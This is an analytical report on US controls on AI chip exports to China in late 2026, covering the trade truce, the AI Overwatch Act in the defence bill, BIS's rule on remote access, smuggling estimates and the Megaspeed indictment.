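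The trade talks probably delayed the Megaspeed listing but didn't stop it. Trump first approved action in May, the month of the Beijing summit, and Commerce waited until 23 November to list the company and six others in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, as reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Lutnick's fear of a trade war would explain much of that six-month wait.

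In Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), published two days before the Megaspeed listing, Bessent said that Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions. He had pushed to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, but was content to leave the rules on direct sales unchanged. The sales ceiling could therefore stay in place through both a quarrel over smuggling and a good summit.

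### How China responded to the November rule

Beijing's first response was angry. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that on 17 November foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised necessary measures. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but neither ministry specified what it would do.

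Both also complained that the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed. The published American commitments from Busan include suspending the Affiliates Rule but nothing on AI chip limits, and Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell. This may be why the Affiliates Rule has followed the truce so closely while the chip limits have not.

A week after the threats, and one day after the Megaspeed listing, China's commerce ministry extended a concession. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States will stay suspended until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told reporters for an article carried by Alaska Native News that the new date is roughly when the tariff deal expires. She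 stressed that China has kept its general licensing system and still bans exports to American military users.

The trade war that Lutnick predicted had not followed by late November. Beijing may have decided that a stable truce was worth more than retaliation, or it may be waiting. Its pause on the wider rare earth controls ends with the truce on 10 January, and its pause on the minerals ban ends 17 days later, so it could reimpose one after the other with little notice. On 25 November, Washington gave it another grievance by announcing plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess factory capacity.

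William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, told China Money Network that Trump and Xi were strengthening their relationship before a more confrontational period, because Democrats in the new Congress will press for strict chip controls. The two presidents will be negotiating over the January deadline just as the new members take their seats.

Another short extension of the truce seems the most likely outcome, since both governments chose one in November and neither has prepared the public for a break. The Affiliates Rule should then stay suspended. The data-centre rule would be a better test of the view that chip limits follow the trade talks. If BIS suspends or weakens it as part of a new truce, as it did with the Affiliates Rule in 2025, the talks determine more of US export controls than the 2026 record suggests. If the truce is renewed and the rule stays,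 Beijing will have accepted a major tightening without retaliating, and officials who want further controls will find Lutnick's warning easier to dismiss.

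## Whether Congress will write the limit into law

BIS set the sales ceiling by regulation and can change it the same way, without approval from outside the executive branch. If Congress wrote the ceiling into law, changing it would require both houses to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto.

The critics who want to freeze the performance limit need a statute, because a president who disagrees with them can change a regulation. A fixed limit in law would work against people who want China to buy slightly outdated American chips, because they need the limit to rise as chips improve. If the president uses the limits to bargain with Beijing, a statutory ban would let him threaten tighter controls but not offer better chips.

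By 9 December 2026 Congress was close to banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027.

### How the GAIN AI Act failed

In September 2025 Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed adding the GAIN AI Act to that year's defence bill. Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, sponsored the act. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American companies before selling them to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). It set no performance limit. Exporters applying for a licence would have had to certify that American customers had priority, as Mondaq explains.

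On 9 October 2025, the Senate passed its defence bill with the measure in it, but House and Senate leaders still had to negotiate a single text from their separate versions. Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have the measure removed, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025.

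Banks says the January 2026 rule on the H200 includes the core principles of GAIN AI, and the rule does require exporters to certify that a sale will not delay American orders. But BIS decides whether to accept the certifications, and it can drop the requirement at any time.

### What changed in 2026

Banks introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate on 30 April 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Warren. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved a version in January. Supporters could present the bill's main ban as the president's own policy, since his administration also refused to let Blackwell chips go to China. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, said the bill would write Trump's prohibition into law. The White House probably found that harder to oppose than GAIN AI, which would have given exporters a new duty.

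In July the bill entered the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill, a package of changes that senior senators agree in advance. Its sponsors had by then cut the ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report the office reposted. The defence bill stalled for other reasons. Senate Democrats voted against opening debate because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, and the House passed its own version by only 216 to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026).

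In August three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, urged House leaders to keep the chip bills in the final text. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills. Democrats also pressed the issue. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Senate Democratic leader Charles Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about Trump's meeting with Xi in September.

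The last person who had to agree was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Scott consented as chairman on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang, and the reports mention no committee vote.

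The Business Times credits fresh criticism of Huang and Nvidia with persuading lawmakers to back the package. Scott made the decision before the hearing, so the hearing cannot explain it, and the measures had been in the Senate package since July. The Megaspeed scandal, which had been building for weeks, probably made it harder to remove the measures, as had been done in 2025.

### Which chips the Overwatch Act covers

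The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Banks introduced it in April, divides data-centre chips into two groups. Negotiators have since changed the bill, so the April details are only a guide to the final law.

A "covered" chip is one that falls under BIS's existing entries for AI chips and computers, works much like one that does, or meets a numerical test. The bill copies the speed and density thresholds of entry 3A090 and adds a bandwidth test, which a chip meets with any of these:

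- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second or more
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB per second or more
- a sum of the two of 1,700 GB per second or more

The bandwidth test would close the gap that the Institute for Progress described in 2025. Nvidia's H20 falls below the speed and density thresholds, but its memory bandwidth is almost three times the new limit. The law would therefore require a licence to export it, even if BIS changed or withdrew its 2025 letter to Nvidia.

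A "restricted" chip is a covered chip that meets any of three stricter tests:

- a TPP of 21,000 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 21 or more
- a launch date after 1 January 2026, combined with speed and density that reach the 3A090 thresholds

The 21,000 figure is the January sales ceiling. The density test would stop Nvidia from cutting a Blackwell chip in half to get under it. A B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. One die alone would have a TPP of 18,000, below the ceiling, but a density of 18,000 ÷ 800 = 22.5. The H200's density is 19.4, so the density limit falls between the two generations.

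| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Group under the April text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Covered, because of its memory bandwidth |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered |
| Half of a B200 | 18,000 | 22.5 | Restricted |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 22.5 | Restricted |
| A new chip with the H200's figures, launched in 2027 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Restricted, because of its launch date |

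Over several years, the launch date would matter most. Among chips as fast as the H200, only those already on sale at the start of 2026 could go to China, and manufacturers will eventually stop making them. Nvidia could still apply to sell a new chip that is as slow as the H20 but has very fast memory, because the bandwidth test applies only to the covered group.

The restrictions apply to buyers in China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. The State Department could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo.

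### What BIS could still approve

The April text would require BIS to refuse every application to sell a restricted chip to these buyers. BIS could approve sales of covered chips, but only by individual licence.

At least 30 days before approving a licence application, BIS would have to send it and the proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, with the buyer's name and the number of chips. The wait would be 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, a period that includes Congress's summer recess.

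The April text contains no procedure for Congress to block licences during the 30 days, although Faisal describes the period as a window for doing so. Congress would have to pass a measure that the president could veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its vote alone. In 2019 both houses passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. The 30 days would therefore mainly give Congress information and time to put pressure on BIS.

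BIS would also have to certify several things about each sale. In the April text, these include that the buyer does not and will not support China's military or intelligence services, even indirectly, and that the sale will not harm the American lead in installed computing power. Read literally, the second promise rules out almost any sale that adds to China's supply:

New lead = old lead × Chinese supply ÷ (Chinese supply + imports)

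If China makes 400,000 H200-equivalents in a year and imports another 80,000, the American lead in that year's new computing power falls by a sixth. BIS could sign only if it judged this loss harmless or believed the imports would replace Huawei's chips.

The December version seems less strict. Banks's summary, published in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), lists certifications that exports will not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. Exporters already make much the same promises under the January rule. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to vouch for them to Congress.

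### The H200 and the end of the ban

The April text was much stricter about the H200. It would have cancelled every existing licence to sell covered chips to the listed countries, including those for the 879,868 chips BIS had approved for China by May. BIS would then have had to refuse new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, and the text set no deadline for the strategy.

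Banks's December summary includes the strategy but neither of these steps. According to the summary, the act codifies the controls in the H200 rule, so it seems unlikely to cancel the licences issued under that rule. BIS can probably keep approving H200s, though nothing in the summary requires it to. The administration would still decide whether H200s can go to China, even though Warren summed up part of the package as "Don't send chips to China".

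The strategy could improve the debate over whether to sell American chips to China. The April text requires Commerce to estimate China's chip production and determine whether China would put less effort into making its own chips if it could buy American ones. Commerce has so far defended the sales without publishing such an analysis.

The outcome after 18 months is less clear. The April text set no end date for the ban and fixed the performance figures until 24 months after Commerce submitted the strategy. BIS could then change the figures if it consulted the two committees, found no harm to national security and won a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which includes several departments.

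If negotiators only shortened this period to 18 months, the ban will continue until BIS decides to loosen it. If they wrote in an end date, the ban will expire automatically, and BIS's own regulation will again be the only limit. In July, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) gave the length as "for 18 months". The December summary gives it as "at least 18 months", which fits the first reading better but does not rule out the second.

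An 18-month ban signed into law in late December 2026 would end in June 2028, seven months before the next presidential term. By then the first Blackwell chips will be more than three years old, and Huang could argue for selling them as he did for the H200. A short ban would therefore suit people who favour selling older chips almost as well as it would suit the critics.

### Remote access, exemptions and waivers

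Faisal reports that the package includes language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, on Chinese AI companies that remotely use advanced chips in foreign data centres. The April text did little about this. BIS restricted the practice by regulation in November 2026, and a statute would make it harder for a later administration to drop the restriction. A statute could also protect the restriction in court, since BIS had held for years that the export regulations did not cover renting out computing power.

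One part of the April text would loosen the rules. American companies that the government designates as trusted could send chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence. These companies would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, check their customers and undergo yearly audits or attest that they comply. Owners in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of such a company.

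The April text gives the president no waiver, and Banks's December summary doesn't mention one. If the final law lets him waive the ban for national security reasons, he could approve a Blackwell sale by signing a finding. The 1997 supercomputer law shows how little a weak requirement achieves. It required presidents to report to Congress before raising the limit, and they kept raising it.

Even a ban without a waiver depends on the executive branch to apply it. In January 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app or have it banned, and he extended that order repeatedly. If BIS licensed a banned chip, opponents would find it hard to sue, because the export control statute the bill amends exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary court review. But a company that shipped without a licence would take a large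 risk, because prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges and a new president takes office in 2029.

### The case against the measures

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, wants the defence bill to pass without the chip bills. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) warns of harm to the AI chip industry. Many technology companies opposed all three chip bills in July. Attaching them to the defence bill also means that a member who opposes them has to vote against the whole year's military policy to reject them. This is a fair complaint about procedure, though Congress had been debating versions of the Overwatch Act for a year.

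A more substantial objection is that technology changes faster than statutes. Data-centre chips are less likely than the computers of the 1990s to become everyday products that exceed a legal limit, but the test based on launch date could still produce odd results. A new American data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 would be banned from China, even though Huawei already sells a chip there, the 910C, that is more than twice as fast. The ban would protect Huawei from competition in a performance range where China can already make its own chips, though not yet enough of them.

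The president would also lose the option of offering Blackwell chips to Beijing. That loss looks small, since Trump did not trade them for anything in 2026, and he might even benefit from being able to tell Xi that Congress has forbidden the sale.

Trump's position is mixed. The administration had given no public view of the bills by mid-July, and a month later Semafor reported White House opposition. Yet the main ban matches his existing policy, and the Business Times report of 9 December mentions no veto threat. Congress might also override a veto, as it did within ten days when Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020.

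### The final votes and the new Congress

The House's final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House Rules Committee, 2026), is dated 8 December. It contains the Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act (on tracking chips after export) and the MATCH Act (on chipmaking machines). The Rules Committee was due to take it up on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Neither chamber had held its final vote when these reports appeared.

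Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and the leaders who had to agree to the chip measures have done so. The House's narrow vote in July is a poor guide to the outcome because it fell largely along party lines, on a version the two chambers had not yet negotiated. The main risk is delay, since a bill that has not passed both houses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again. A ban on Blackwell-class sales to China has an estimated 90 percent chance of becoming law by the end of January.

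The Democrats won both houses in November, so the committees that receive BIS's notices will have Democratic chairs. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, is in line to lead it. Every proposed H200 licence would then go to a chair who opposes the sales and can call officials to explain them. BIS may approve fewer chips as a result, even if the ceiling stays the same.

The new Congress is very unlikely to repeal the ban. It could extend the ban in the defence bill for fiscal year 2028, which should pass around December 2027, about six months before the ban's 18 months run out. Forbidding H200 sales by law would be harder, because Trump would have to sign the measure or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. The House committee's vote of 42 to 2 for the Overwatch Act suggests that many Republicans support controls, but voting to override a president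 of their own party is a much bigger step. The chance that a law banning H200 sales is enacted during 2027 is perhaps 15 percent.

If Congress drops the chip measures at the last moment, Democrats will probably bring them back early in 2027, and may prefer something closer to the 30-month freeze that senators of both parties proposed in December 2025. If the measures pass, the wording on expiry, waivers and existing H200 licences will determine how firmly the law binds the president. BIS's first notice of a new H200 licence would then be an early sign of how seriously officials take the certifications.

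## Whether Chinese buying through other countries can be stopped

Even a statutory ban on Blackwell sales to China would achieve little if Chinese companies could get the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Until November 2026 they could legally rent the chips there, and smugglers have brought others into China. The United States has been working on versions of this problem since 2015, when it was mainly worried about supercomputers for nuclear weapons research.

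### Supercomputers and the Entity List

In February 2015 BIS added four Chinese organisations to the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had built Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, with Intel processors. BIS believed China was using the Tianhe machines for work on nuclear explosives, and the government refused Intel a licence to supply processors for an upgrade.

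The university finished the upgrade with accelerators it designed itself. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors, became the world's fastest supercomputer. The listing did not cause that project, which had started well before it, but it also did not keep China out of the field.

BIS then restricted the suppliers. It listed the server maker Sugon in 2019, seven supercomputing organisations including the chip designer Phytium in 2021, and Inspur Group, one of the world's largest server makers, in 2023. Inspur's subsidiaries could keep buying until BIS listed several of them in March 2025. Under the suspended Affiliates Rule, the 2023 listing would also have covered Inspur's majority-owned subsidiaries.

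A listing also works only if sellers find out who the customer really is. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling to the National University of Defense Technology through a front. The sales began in 2015, the year the university was listed, and continued until 2021. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported that other listed universities had obtained Nvidia's chips.

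In October 2022 BIS added a control based on how goods will be used, and the Federal Register notice of the following year kept it. The control covers even ordinary goods if the seller knows they are for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100,000 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200,000 trillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres).

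Many AI clusters meet that definition. Nvidia's H20 performs about 44 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, so about 4,550 of them in one hall count as a supercomputer, even though each is below the limits for individual chips. The government cited the risk of H20s being used in supercomputers when it restricted the chip in April 2025. But the control applied to supercomputers in China, so a Chinese company could use one in Malaysia instead.

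### Renting and buying abroad

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains why export rules did not cover rented computing power for so long. BIS had always understood an export as something crossing a border, such as a machine, or code that a customer downloads. Someone who sends data to a computer abroad and gets results back receives neither. BIS applied this reasoning to rented computing power in a 2009 opinion, and also to software that foreigners use on an American server without downloading it.

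That made sense when few people rented computers for anything of military importance. By 2025 it meant that a company in Shanghai could use chips that nobody could legally ship there. The Wall Street Journal reported that November on one such arrangement, which did not require anyone to break the law. An Indonesian data centre installed about 2,300 Blackwell chips for INF Tech, a Chinese AI company.

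Selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary already required a licence, but when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some companies doubted whether that older requirement still applied. According to Quartz (2026), it was unclear whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had used this doubt to acquire Blackwell chips without licences. A law firm's note, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), says BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 resolved an ambiguity that the end of enforcement had created.

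The guidance did little about chips already in place. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that genuine data centre operators could keep using and servicing them until BIS said otherwise. BIS probably had little choice, since it had left the licensing requirement unclear for a year and could not easily recover the hardware.

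### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the rental gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The document almost never uses the term "AI" because, under an executive order on "Super Intelligence", the government now writes "SI" instead, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip.

The rule leaves the old opinions partly standing. BIS still does not treat renting out computing power as an export. It regulates the chips instead: an exporter needs a licence if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total:

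Aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP of each chip

For the H200, that is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 760 chips.

| Chip | TPP | Chips that add up to 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

The Indonesian cluster would be at about seven times the threshold if its chips match the B200. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which compute as fast as H200s, would be at 2.7 times the threshold. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's final training run, which 758 H800s, roughly the most the threshold allows, could complete in about five months. A Chinese company can therefore still train a respectable model abroad without anyone needing a licence, though training one of today's best models in a reasonable time takes far more chips.

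A company might try to rent just under the threshold at each of several sites. BIS anticipated this by counting "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Splitting one training run across sites requires that kind of link, so the provision should work fairly well against large training runs. It is less effective against inference, because a company can run separate copies of a finished model in unconnected data centres and send each user to one of them.

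Much also depends on how BIS counts customers. If it applies the threshold to each Chinese company separately, one data centre could serve ten of them with 700 H200s each. If it adds their use together, the tenth might have almost nothing left to rent. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues for companies to raise in public comments, due by 19 January 2027.

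The control covers chips under entry 3A090 and computers under 4A090, so H20s in foreign data centres remain outside it. Chips that a data centre buys and uses within the United States also appear to be outside it, because nobody exports them. A Chinese company might therefore be able to lawfully rent chips in Virginia that it could not rent in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Investigators could at least reach the American operator easily.

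BIS will review applications case by case. A Singaporean company that wants to rent H200s in Singapore to a Chinese company therefore gets a review on the merits, even though the Chinese company would face a presumption of denial if it wanted to own the same chips there. BIS may refuse most of these applications, but the text does not require it to.

### Existing services and the exemption for recommendations

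The control still applies after a chip is delivered. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. The control also covers chips built into a foreign-made machine, even if they make up only a small share of the machine's value. Other US rules often ignore American parts in that case.

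Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". American officials cannot easily make an Indonesian operator switch off a customer, but they can refuse it the next generation of chips. A large cloud company that buys new hardware every year will take that threat seriously, but it may not deter a firm that was created to serve one Chinese customer and has already installed all the chips it needs.

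Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments can be contested. The companies had relied on BIS's own published opinions. But few of them will want to sue the agency that decides whether they get more chips, and the export control statute allows little court review.

The licence requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as ones that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network. The bureau exempted them on the grounds that they do not pose the same security threat. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has obvious uses for such systems abroad. Without the exemption, the rule would have disrupted services used by hundreds of millions of people.

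The exemption will be difficult to police. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and data centre operators normally do not check what their customers run. Operators could ask for written assurances, or watch for signs typical of large training runs, such as thousands of chips working in step for weeks. Customers running inference would be harder to identify. If BIS tightens one part of the rule after the comment period, the exemption is a likely candidate.

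### Five countries and the chip factories

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. How the five governments respond will affect whether the rule prevents diversion.

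The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS says the possible consequences for governments that tolerate evasion include import restrictions and a worse status under US export rules. The power to add countries probably matters more than which five are on the list now, because a smuggling network can move to a sixth within months.

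Other changes cover chips that Chinese companies have made to order. In 2024, chips that TSMC had made for a Chinese designer, Sophgo, were found in Huawei's AI processors. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring factories to presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. They could do so, for example, by having an approved packaging company confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading AI processor.

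The November rule removes some of these routes for designers that are based, or have a parent company, in places where AI chips need a licence. Factories and packagers will have to apply to BIS for more of their orders. This could delay ordinary phone or car chips, but it will also make it harder for a design house in Singapore with a hidden Chinese owner to place an order.

### How many chips reach China illegally

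Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China, because there are no public records of these sales. The most careful early estimate, made by CNAS researchers in June 2025, was that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in the previous year, with a median of 140,000. The researchers worked from press investigations, market reports and known cases, and judged how much these missed. If most of the chips were H100-class, the median equals about a third of the 400,000 H200-equivalents that China was expected to make in 2026.

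The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company records and found that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction. Court cases give other partial figures. The table converts dollar amounts into numbers of chips at $40,000 to $60,000 each, a rough range for the cost of a chip and its share of a server.

| Evidence | Value | Approximate number of chips |
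|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, three months of 2025 | at least $1 billion | 17,000 to 25,000 |
| Prosecution over Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion | 42,000 to 63,000 |
| Prosecution in Houston, announced December 2025 | $160 million | 2,700 to 4,000 |

These figures may overlap, so they can't simply be added together. But they make the lower end of the CNAS range look too low, at least for the period since 2024. If the allegations in New York are true, one network alone moved several times 10,000 chips. The upper end is harder to test because prosecutors see only the schemes they discover, and there is no way to know what share of all schemes those are.

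Smuggled chips also cost more than the same chips bought legally, and they are worth less to their owners because Nvidia does not support them and repairs are difficult. A company would have trouble assembling a cluster of 50,000 identical chips through smuggling. These drawbacks help explain why renting was attractive. If the November rule makes renting harder, smuggling may grow.

Prosecutions have increased. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration by mid-November. The Houston case shows how awkward the overall policy had become. Prosecutors announced it on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, one of the chips the defendants had allegedly smuggled.

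### Megaspeed

The largest public controversy concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* says that Megaspeed was once 7Road International, part of a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state, and that it quickly became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. A Bloomberg investigation in December 2025 found that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data centres seemed to account for. Bloomberg did not find clear evidence at that point that the chips had gone illegally to China, according to Thairath Online.

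Megaspeed rejected the chip-smuggling allegations in a statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). It said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and found "no evidence of any violations". Nvidia also said that its inspections had accounted for every chip and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

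The official timeline is less reassuring than those statements. According to the Department of Justice, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation. Agencies don't usually treat a company this way after clearing it, though none of this proves diversion.

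Nvidia's "no sell" list did not stop Megaspeed from getting its chips. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that the imports continued after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. By the same rough conversion, $787m would be some 13,000 to 20,000 chips. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through server makers and distributors, and Jensen Huang told senators that diversion probably happened at the level of a "customer's customer's customer". Imports into Southeast Asia don't prove diversion, but they do show that a manufacturer's blacklist is weak unless every reseller applies it.

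BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after a long dispute between officials. On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, announced in the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The indictment added Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, to an existing case against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang. Prosecutors say that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China. They also say that one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar.

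According to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report, the indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped move Nvidia technology to China while presenting itself as a lawful cloud company. Prosecutors also cite a message from July 2025, the month after the BIS visit to Megaspeed, in which Liaw allegedly asked Shao to order 256 servers quickly. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 2,048 chips, as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

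No court has yet tested these allegations. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Shao and Chang are at large. A broker charged in the original case pleaded guilty in October, before prosecutors publicly added the claims about Megaspeed. The indictment charges three individuals, not the company, which calls its business "legitimate and lawful" and says it is investigating internally.

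| Claim | Source of the claim | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025 | Department of Justice | Confirmed |
| Megaspeed imported Nvidia chips worth $787 million after that | Bloomberg | Reported from outside the company |
| Defendants diverted servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers | Prosecutors | Alleged, awaiting trial |
| Inspections found no violations | Megaspeed | Disputed by the later charges |
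| Megaspeed executives had contact with a Chinese spy agency | Intelligence sources cited by The New York Times | Unproven, with no charge |
| Nvidia or its chief executive took part | Nobody in the indictment | Not alleged |

Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, thinks the charges are the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. Singapore is separately investigating suspected corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers, and that investigation could succeed or fail regardless of the New York case.

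Prosecutors allege that the defendants used fake equipment to deceive inspectors after the real servers had left for China, which is the most worrying part of the case for anyone designing controls. They have not said that this happened at the inspections Megaspeed cites in its defence. But if the deception worked anywhere, a clean inspection is much weaker evidence than Nvidia and Megaspeed suggested in 2025. Inspectors need to confirm the identity of individual chips, preferably while they are running, as well as count the servers.

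### What BIS can enforce

BIS has a small budget for this work. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026, which has to cover all export controls, not only those on chips. The alleged Super Micro scheme was worth more than ten times the 2026 budget. In 2025, one BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, the region with most of the suspected diversion.

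The joint statement with the Justice Department reports more impressive results, with penalties across all export cases up eighteen-fold from the Biden administration. But penalties are a poor measure of how many chips the bureau stops, because one or two settlements with large companies can dominate the total. Most people who move chips through small trading companies lack the US assets and the good reason to settle that Cadence had.

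The November rule gives BIS more work, because the bureau must decide licence applications for five more countries, review data centres with Chinese customers and check that the exempt American companies file their reports. The rule also shifts much of the work to companies, since exporters, data centres and foundries must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Large companies already have compliance departments that can do this, but having one does not guarantee that the checks are done properly. Liaw allegedly pressed Super Micro's compliance staff to hurry when they questioned suspicious orders.

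More money would help, though how much would depend on how BIS spent it. A few more officers in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur could visit far more data centres, but each visit would show them only where the chips were that day.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Chips that could report their own location would fill that gap, and Congress is close to requiring something similar. The Chip Security Act is on track to pass within days as part of the defence bill, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to or moves within a foreign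 country.

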